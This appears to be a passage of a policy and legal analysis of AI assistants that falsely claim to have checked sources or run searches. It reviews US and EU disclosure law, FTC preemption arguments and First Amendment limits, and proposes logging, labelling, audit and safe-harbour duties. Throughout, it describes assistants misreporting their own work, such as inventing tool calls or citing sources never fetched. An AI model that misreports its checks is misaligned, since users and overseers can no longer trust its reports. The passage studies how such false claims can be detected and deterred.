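A tendency to report checks that never happened is arguably a limitation that the developer should disclose. If the developer disclosed it, the parenting app's company would have trouble claiming that a false "I checked" was unforeseeable, but the parent would probably never see the disclosure.

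Developers must also publish a summary of the content they used to train their models. California's AB 2013 has required a similar summary since January 2026. These summaries might show that a model's training data included old recall notices, but not whether the assistant checked any notices before answering the parent.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are closer to what an investigator would need. Article 12 requires such systems to log events automatically, and Article 13 requires instructions that include information on accuracy. The Digital Omnibus postponed both until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

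If a recruitment assistant tells an employer that it has read all 200 applications, the system's log might help to test that claim once Article 12 applies. But the article doesn't expressly require a log entry for every file the assistant opens, so a company could comply and still lack the evidence needed.

### Proposals about accuracy

A bill introduced in New York in 2025 would require generative AI systems to warn users that their output may be inaccurate. That warning wouldn't contradict an assistant's false claim that it had checked a particular answer.

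Another New York bill would stop companies from disclaiming liability when a chatbot's misleading or incorrect information causes a user financial loss. This would be more useful to a parent who bought a recalled seat because an assistant falsely said it had checked for recalls. But as introduced, neither bill treats a false claim of checking as a separate wrong, so neither would clearly help if the seat had not been recalled.

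### The federal challenge to state AI laws

The Trump administration wants a single national AI policy and is trying to limit what states can require. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, called for a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard. It also directed the FTC to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs.

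A federal statute can override state law, which lawyers call preemption, but an executive order can't do so by itself. Congress can preempt state law expressly or by regulating a field so completely that it leaves no room for the states. Federal law also preempts a state law that conflicts with it, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's purpose.

In its draft statement on AI accuracy, the FTC accepts that the FTC Act doesn't expressly preempt state law, but argues that the Act preempts state laws that conflict with it. The FTC's example is Colorado's AI Act, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC argues that a company might make its system less accurate to avoid liability for outputs that disadvantage protected groups. If the company didn't tell its customers, the FTC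 says, it would be deceiving them, so Section 5 would preempt the state law to the extent that the two conflict.

Colorado had already revised the law by then. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* reports that the state repealed and modified it to make existing civil rights laws the standard for judging bias. The FTC missed its March deadline under the executive order, and some observers assumed it had dropped the idea. The agency published the draft almost four months late and applied its argument to the revised law.

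The main objection is that a company can obey both the FTC Act and Colorado's law by disclosing what it does, which the draft itself allows. The law firm Steptoe therefore describes disclosure as a way to comply with both, although it notes that the FTC gives little guidance on what wording would be enough.

ICLE contrasts this with *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), in which the U.S. Supreme Court found a real conflict because state law required stronger warnings on generic drugs, while federal rules prevented their makers from changing the labels on their own. ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it similarly impossible to comply with Section 5. It makes this criticism even though it agrees with the FTC that a patchwork of state AI rules can harm innovation.

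The FTC could argue instead that Colorado's law obstructs the purpose of Section 5. But Section 5 has coexisted with state consumer protection laws for decades, and courts generally presume that Congress did not intend to displace state law in this field. ICLE also expects courts to give the FTC's view little deference, because the draft is only guidance. The ACLU (2026) calls the draft "a thinly veiled attempt to preempt state law regulation of AI".

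The FTC's argument would hardly affect the state rules in the table, even if a court accepted it. The argument is about laws that might make answers less accurate, but a notice that the user is talking to AI adds true information. A state law requiring an assistant to disclose whether it had searched would support Section 5's purpose, so a company would be more likely to challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment than to rely on the FTC's argument.

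So far, the draft hasn't displaced any state law, and states can still enforce their AI disclosure laws unless Congress or a court stops them.

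## Disclosure duties about checking that developers could meet

Since existing AI disclosure rules don't cover checking, a regulator or legislature could require companies to use the activity log in four ways.

| Duty | How it works | Main cost | What it would catch | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on verification claims that the activity log doesn't support | Software compares each answer with the log before the user sees it | False alarms, which make the assistant rewrite honest answers | Answers A and B | Train the assistant to say "It is clear" instead of "I checked" |
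| Label on each answer | Software writes a short label from the log | Changes to the app, and some of users' attention | Missing searches behind Answers A to D | Run a token search and ignore the results |
| Record of checks on request | The company keeps the log and supplies it to users or investigators | Storage, security and staff time | Individual false claims, after the event | Log too little, or delete it early |
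| Published rates of false claims | The company or an auditor tests a sample of verification claims | Reviewing the sample | Patterns across many users | Test easy tasks, or choose a flattering definition |

The FTC could write any of these duties into an order against a company that had deceived its users. Sayyed points out that the agency would have to use the slower rulemaking procedure in Section 18 of the FTC Act, which includes advance notice and hearings, to bind a whole industry. Congress or a state could also pass a law.

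### A ban on claims that the log does not support

Under a ban, an assistant could write "I checked the recall database" only if the log contained a completed query to that database. The company's software would hold each draft answer while it compared any claims of checking with the log. If a claim had no matching entry, the software would return the draft to the model for rewriting, with a note that no search had run.

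Researchers have already built prototypes. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs each tool writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a few facts from the output. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model can't access, so the model can't forge a receipt for a search that didn't happen. Another program then compares the model's answer with the receipts.

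Basu tested the system on 1,800 scripted scenarios, of which 1,200 contained a planted error. It caught 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers and added less than 15 milliseconds per answer. It caught 94% of invented tool calls but only 78% of citations to sources the assistant had never fetched, the kind of error in Answer C.

Real answers are harder to check than scripted ones. In *Epistemic Guard*, Maxwell (2026) tested a similar checker on 60 replies from models using live tools, having made some of the tools fail. The checker caught 25 of the 26 unsupported replies but also flagged 13 of the 34 supported ones. Seven of these false alarms were honest reports that the assistant had tried something and failed. A company that blocked every flagged answer would therefore block some of the honest answers that the ban is meant to encourage. Maxwell designed the checker mainly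 for claims about actions that change something, such as sending an email, so its error rates could differ for claims like "I checked".

False alarms matter more when most verification claims are true. The assistant in the earlier example writes "I checked" 50,000 times a day, and 1,000 of those claims are false. If the error rates from these two tests applied to it, the results would be roughly as follows.

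| Error rates from | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu's scripted test | 910 | 1,960 | 32% |
| Maxwell's live test | 960 | 18,700 | 5% |

A flag is a good reason to rewrite an answer or run the missing search, but it is poor evidence that the company broke the law. Maxwell accepts false alarms because each one leads only to a rewrite, whereas a missed false claim can do lasting damage.

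The ban also needs an exception for checks that leave no log entry, such as re-reading the user's message. A company could exploit this by letting its assistant make vague claims like "I've double-checked this." The larger gap is that a company could comply by having its assistant say only "It is clear." That would remove the false statement, but the parent still wouldn't know that nobody had looked anything up.

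### A label for the car seat

A label would close that gap, because it would appear whether or not the assistant claimed to have checked. Ordinary software should write the label from the log, without involving the model. *TRACER* (2026) trained a model to record which tool results supported its answers, and those records were only 77.5% accurate on traceability. Labels with that many errors would create new false claims of checking.

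Suppose the parent asks "Is this seat under recall?" about an invented model, the T200. The software records which source the assistant searched, when, how much it read and what the search returned. This table shows what the parent would see in three situations.

| | The assistant read the notices | The assistant saw only titles | The assistant looked nothing up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Recall database, notices for this manufacturer | Recall database, notices for this manufacturer | None |
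| Time | 5 December 2026, 14:02 | 5 December 2026, 14:02 | None |
| Part read | Full text of 3 out of 3 notices | Titles of 12 out of 12 notices | None |
| Result | "T200" appears in no notice | "T200" appears in no title | None |
| Label | "Searched the recall database today at 14:02. Read all 3 notices for this manufacturer." | "Searched the recall database today at 14:02. Read 12 titles but no full notices." | "Answered from memory, with no search." |
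| Answer | "None of the 3 notices lists the T200." | "No title mentions the T200, but the notices themselves might." | "I haven't looked this up, so I can't tell you whether the T200 is under recall. You can search the recall database with the model number on the seat." |

In the last situation, the model first drafts "It is clear". The software finds no log entry for a search and sends the draft back with that information. The model then writes the longer answer. If the search tool had returned an error, the label would instead read "Tried to search the recall database today at 14:02, but the search failed."

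For a safety question, running a search would be better than labeling the answer to say that none was run. Searching costs money, which gives companies a reason not to do it. Labels would at least let customers see when an assistant hasn't searched, and they could then choose one that does.

A label is only as accurate as the tool's report of what it did, and Jeffries found tools whose reports overstated what they had searched. The record should therefore state the tool's limits, including how many notices matched and how many the tool returned. Companies can look for such problems with little effort. Jeffries asked a coding agent to inspect the source code of the archive system that used these tools. The agent found the remaining known defects and twelve more, although Jeffries had written the instructions with the known defects in mind.

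The easiest way to evade the labelling duty is to have the assistant query the database, ignore the result and answer from memory, because the label would still be accurate. A company could also pad the label with irrelevant sources, because "Read 14 pages" looks thorough even if none of the pages is about the T200.

### Opening a page and understanding it

Even when no one is trying to evade the duty, a log shows only that the software passed a page to the model, not that the model understood the page or that the page supports the answer.

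*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. When the folder contained only the documents needed for the answer, the models were wrong 11% to 17% of the time. When it also contained irrelevant documents, they were wrong 20% to 33% of the time, and each correct answer cost 1.6 to 7 times as much. Some of the study's conclusions depended on how Sánchez graded the answers.

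Sánchez recommends that every claim have a receipt tracing it to the specific evidence that supports it. A collection of these receipts is a claim-to-evidence ledger. For the car seat, the ledger would link "None of the 3 notices lists the T200" to the text of those notices, instead of only recording a visit to the database.

Such a ledger also has to prevent companies from attaching genuine evidence to the wrong claim. In the system described by *Actions with Receipts* (2026), each receipt identifies the claim, the exact passage, the version of the source and the steps that led to the claim. The checker still accepted about 7% of unsupported claims in the main test, and 9% when the kinds of failure were new to it.

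Checkers that accept fewer false claims tend to reject more true ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared their strict program for tracing numbers in AI-written papers with a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. People had already traced 158 of the numbers to the right source and failed to trace another 53.

| | Traceable numbers accepted | Untraceable numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict program | 78 of 158 (49%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |
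| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 19 of 53 (36%) |

The two methods worked best together. Both accepted 52 of the numbers that the researchers hadn't used to tune the program, and 51 of those were traceable. A company could therefore display "Evidence found" when two different checkers both accept a claim. It shouldn't display "Unsupported" for every other claim, because many of those would be true.

More advanced cryptography wouldn't solve this problem. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without the verifier rerunning the model. But Basu points out that these proofs take minutes per query and that a model can run exactly as designed and still produce a false answer. The proof would therefore be valid even if the model falsely said it had checked something.

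### A record that users and investigators can request

A label has room for only a few facts. If the seat later turned out to be under recall, the parent, the FTC or a court might want to know exactly what the assistant had searched for.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on such records, recommends that they include the tool, its input format, the values the assistant sent, the result and whatever later used it. The values sent would show whether the assistant had searched for the T200 or for a different seat. Recording how the model later used the result is harder, because part of that happens inside the neural network.

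A company that controls its own log could also change it after a complaint. Maxwell's system makes later changes detectable by signing each entry and linking it to the previous one. It detected all 200 altered receipts in one test. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic already signs its models' reasoning text and that Google signs both reasoning and tool calls. These signatures let the provider confirm that nobody has altered the material, but outsiders can't verify them independently.

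*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should vouch for the receipt. In the car seat example, the recall database's operator would confirm that the query had arrived, and the AI company couldn't fake that confirmation by itself. But the operator of a public database has little reason to do this extra work for AI companies.

The law would need a minimum retention period, because a company could otherwise evade the duty by deleting the log early. It should also let a court or regulator hold a missing record against the company, or a company with something to hide would benefit from losing it. The log must also cover every tool. Maxwell notes that his system's guarantee fails if the agent can reach a tool by another route.

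Few users would request these records, so the main benefit would be to investigators, who could ask for thousands at once.

### Published rates and the arithmetic of audits

To publish a rate of false verification claims, a company would draw a random sample of its assistant's claims to have checked something, compare each with the log of what the assistant did, and report the share that were false. Reporting false claims as a share of all answers would make the problem look smaller, because the total would include answers that make no claim of checking.

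The definition of a check can also change the result. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if the agent saw at least one line of it. By that standard, agents opened every file in about a third of reviews, but they saw every distinctive line in only 19%. A company that used the one-line standard would find fewer false claims of a full review, so the law would have to define a check before companies published any results.

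Auditors also need to know how much a clean sample proves. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work this out for a long AI-written report of which someone checks only a part. If *f* of the report's *n* claims are false and an auditor checks *b* of them at random, the chance of missing every false claim is

C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*)

C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*, and the top of the fraction counts the choices that avoid all the false ones. With two false claims and five checked, the chance of missing both is 56/252, or 22%, for a report of ten claims and 501,942/658,008, or 76%, for a report of forty.

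An assistant can make its false claims of checking harder to find by surrounding them with true ones. Auditors should be wary of a report that lists many trivial steps, such as "I opened the folder" and "I read the file names", before an important claim such as "I tested the brakes".

Passing the audit also means less for a long report. Let *p* be the share of reports with no false claims and *q* the chance of missing every false claim in a bad report. The probability that a report that passes has no false claims is

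*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

Suppose half of all reports contain two false claims and the rest contain none. If an auditor checks 5 random claims in a report and finds none false, the probability that the report contains no false claims is 82% for a report of 10 claims but only 57% for a report of 40. To keep this probability at 80% or more, the auditor must check 5 claims out of 10, but 40 out of 80. These calculations assume that the auditor never misjudges a claim.

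An audit across many conversations can use the rule of three, the calculation already applied to Pieces' hallucination rate. If none of *N* random claims is false, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*N*, or 1% for 300 claims. If the auditor finds one false claim among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes claims are independent, but false ones cluster, so an auditor should also sample each tool and each kind of failure separately.

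If an automatic checker does the counting, its own errors distort the published rate. The company can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With a true rate of 2% and the error rates from Basu's test, the checker would flag 5.7% of claims, and the formula would correctly estimate the true rate. But if the real false-alarm rate were 5% and the company assumed 4%, it would publish a rate of 3.1%. People should therefore review at least part of the sample.

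The choice of AI judge also affects the results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had two AI judges apply the same written criteria to 30 papers, and one passed twelve while the other passed six. Rates from different companies would be comparable only if the companies used the same tasks and the same judge.

### Label fatigue and false reassurance

People who see a label on every answer may stop reading it. Research on general warnings gives some support for this worry, although a label that changes with each answer is more informative than a fixed notice. One solution is to require a label only when an answer includes a claim of checking or the question concerns a subject such as health, safety, money or current events. That would make labels rarer and more noticeable, but it would give companies a reason to define those subjects narrowly.

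Other users may trust the label too much. Basu warns that verification systems can "create a false sense of security", because the tool may return wrong data. A parent could easily read "Searched the recall database" as "This seat is safe." The label should therefore describe what the assistant did and avoid words like "Verified". It could also let the parent see the evidence, as the *PaperTrail* (2026) interface does by showing each claim in an answer beside matching evidence from the source papers.

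Users could also wrongly take "Answered from memory" to mean that the answer is wrong. In Basu's test, 71% of claims without any tool evidence were correct. The label would help most where users need higher accuracy than that, as with questions about a child's car seat.

### Privacy, trade secrets and small developers

A record of everything an assistant looked up could reveal a user's illness or legal trouble, and a duty to keep it could override the user's wish to delete it. Basu's receipts reduce the privacy risk by storing a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, instead of the full query. Someone with a copy of the original query can confirm that it matches, but nobody can read the query from the hash. Hashing protects short queries poorly, because anyone with a list of car seat models could hash each one and look for a match. Access controls and a fixed deletion date would still be necessary.

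Companies may also object that logs expose trade secrets, such as how their search tools work. This is a weak objection to the label, which would show the parent only which source the assistant used, when, how much it read and what it found. It is a stronger objection to giving a complete log to every user who asks. As a reasonable compromise, companies could give users the log entries behind their own answers and give regulators the full log in confidence.

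The burden on small companies depends on the duty. Basu and Maxwell both describe their software as open source, and Maxwell's checker runs on an ordinary processor. Jeffries spent less than $75 on model fees for the whole experiment on misleading tool output. So a small company could probably afford labels, but having people review thousands of claims would cost much more. The law could exempt companies below a certain size from publishing rates, or let them rely on the developer's tests of the same model.

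Once someone downloads an open-weight model, its developer can't see that person's logs or control the app's design. The developer therefore couldn't meet a duty to label every answer, and such a duty might discourage it from releasing models. The developer could still test the model before release and publish the results.

### Zauderer and NIFLA

The ban would only stop companies from making false statements, but the other duties would require them to disclose information. In the United States, those duties would be subject to the First Amendment's limits on compelled speech.

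The leading case on commercial disclosures is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose the possible costs. Under *Zauderer*, the government can require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

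The disclosure "Answered from memory, with no search" seems to fit. It states a fact about the company's own service and corrects something users may wrongly assume, much as Ohio's disclosure did.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limits this reasoning. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. The Court also ruled against a requirement that unlicensed centres disclose that they had no licence, even though this was a fact about the centres themselves. The state hadn't shown that the problem was more than hypothetical, and the centres would have had to include 29 words in their advertising, in as many as 13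 languages.

A labelling law would therefore be safer if the label were short and the legislature had evidence that users are misled. A copy test of bare answers like "It is clear" could provide that evidence.

Even some critics of the FTC draft accuracy statement accept that factual disclosures can be constitutional. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) suggest that a law might require companies to publish standard fact sheets about their models and to disclose system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model. They include system prompts partly because these already exist, so the company would not have to write anything new. The same argument supports a duty to supply activity logs.

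The three groups are more doubtful about compulsory test scores, because current AI benchmarks often don't measure what they are supposed to. Published rates of false claims would be hard to get right for the same reason, since they depend heavily on the definition and the judge. The groups prefer to use test results as evidence for claims that companies choose to make. Under that approach, a company that advertised "Our assistant always tells you what it checked" would need data to support the claim, but a company that made no such claim wouldn't have to publish a rate.

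The wording of a disclosure also matters. The groups cite a 2015 D.C. Circuit decision against requiring a company "to publicly condemn itself". A compulsory label reading "This assistant invents searches" would be much harder to defend than one showing whether a search ran.

The main uncertainty is whether *Zauderer* applies to an assistant's answers, because it concerned advertising. If a court treated the answers as fully protected speech, a compulsory label on each one might face a stricter test. This objection would apply less to a duty to give logs to a regulator, because that duty wouldn't add words to the answer.

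### A safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it takes specified steps. The FTC's draft has a similar provision, which lets a company avoid liability by disclosing its system's objectives. Sayyed recommends that the FTC require only accurate, factual disclosure under this provision, so that no company has to adopt the government's opinion of its product.

A safe harbour for verification claims could require a company to:

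- log every tool call where the model can't alter the record
- compare verification claims with the log before users see them
- label answers that involved no search
- audit a random sample regularly and fix any pattern that it finds

In return, the FTC would not seek penalties for an isolated false "I checked". That seems fair, because even a careful company will miss some false claims. The FTC could still order the company to correct the problem, and a parent who lost money could still sue under state law.

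The best argument for a safe harbour is that current law may discourage companies from auditing their own assistants. An internal report that 2% of verification claims are false is evidence that the company knew about the problem, which can increase its liability. A company can avoid creating this evidence by not auditing. A safe harbour would reverse that incentive, provided the protection ended if the company found a pattern and did nothing about it.

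Companies might do the paperwork and little else. The FTC had approved TRUSTe's children's privacy programme as a safe harbour, yet New York's attorney general found that some of its annual reviews were incomplete. Legal protection for AI companies should therefore depend on logs that a regulator can test for itself, not on a certificate from a firm the companies pay.

### Dividing the duties between developer and deployer

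Each duty should fall on the company that can carry it out. The parenting app's company chooses the search tool, designs the screen and can store the log. It should therefore provide the label, keep the records and compare answers with the log. The developer trained the model, so it should measure how often the model reports checks that it didn't make, publish the result and tell its business customers which conditions make the problem worse.

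The division of duties changes if the developer runs the search tool itself, as some do for web searches. The developer then has the best record of what happened, and the app's company can't write an accurate label without that record. The developer should have to send the log entries with the answer, including those of any second model that did part of the work. A company that offers its own model directly to the public would have both sets of duties.

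Neither company should be able to use a contract to avoid its duty. A developer might require customers in its contract to verify all output, while the app's company assumes the developer has already tested the model. The law could require the developer to supply the log entries and the app's company to use them, whatever their contract says.
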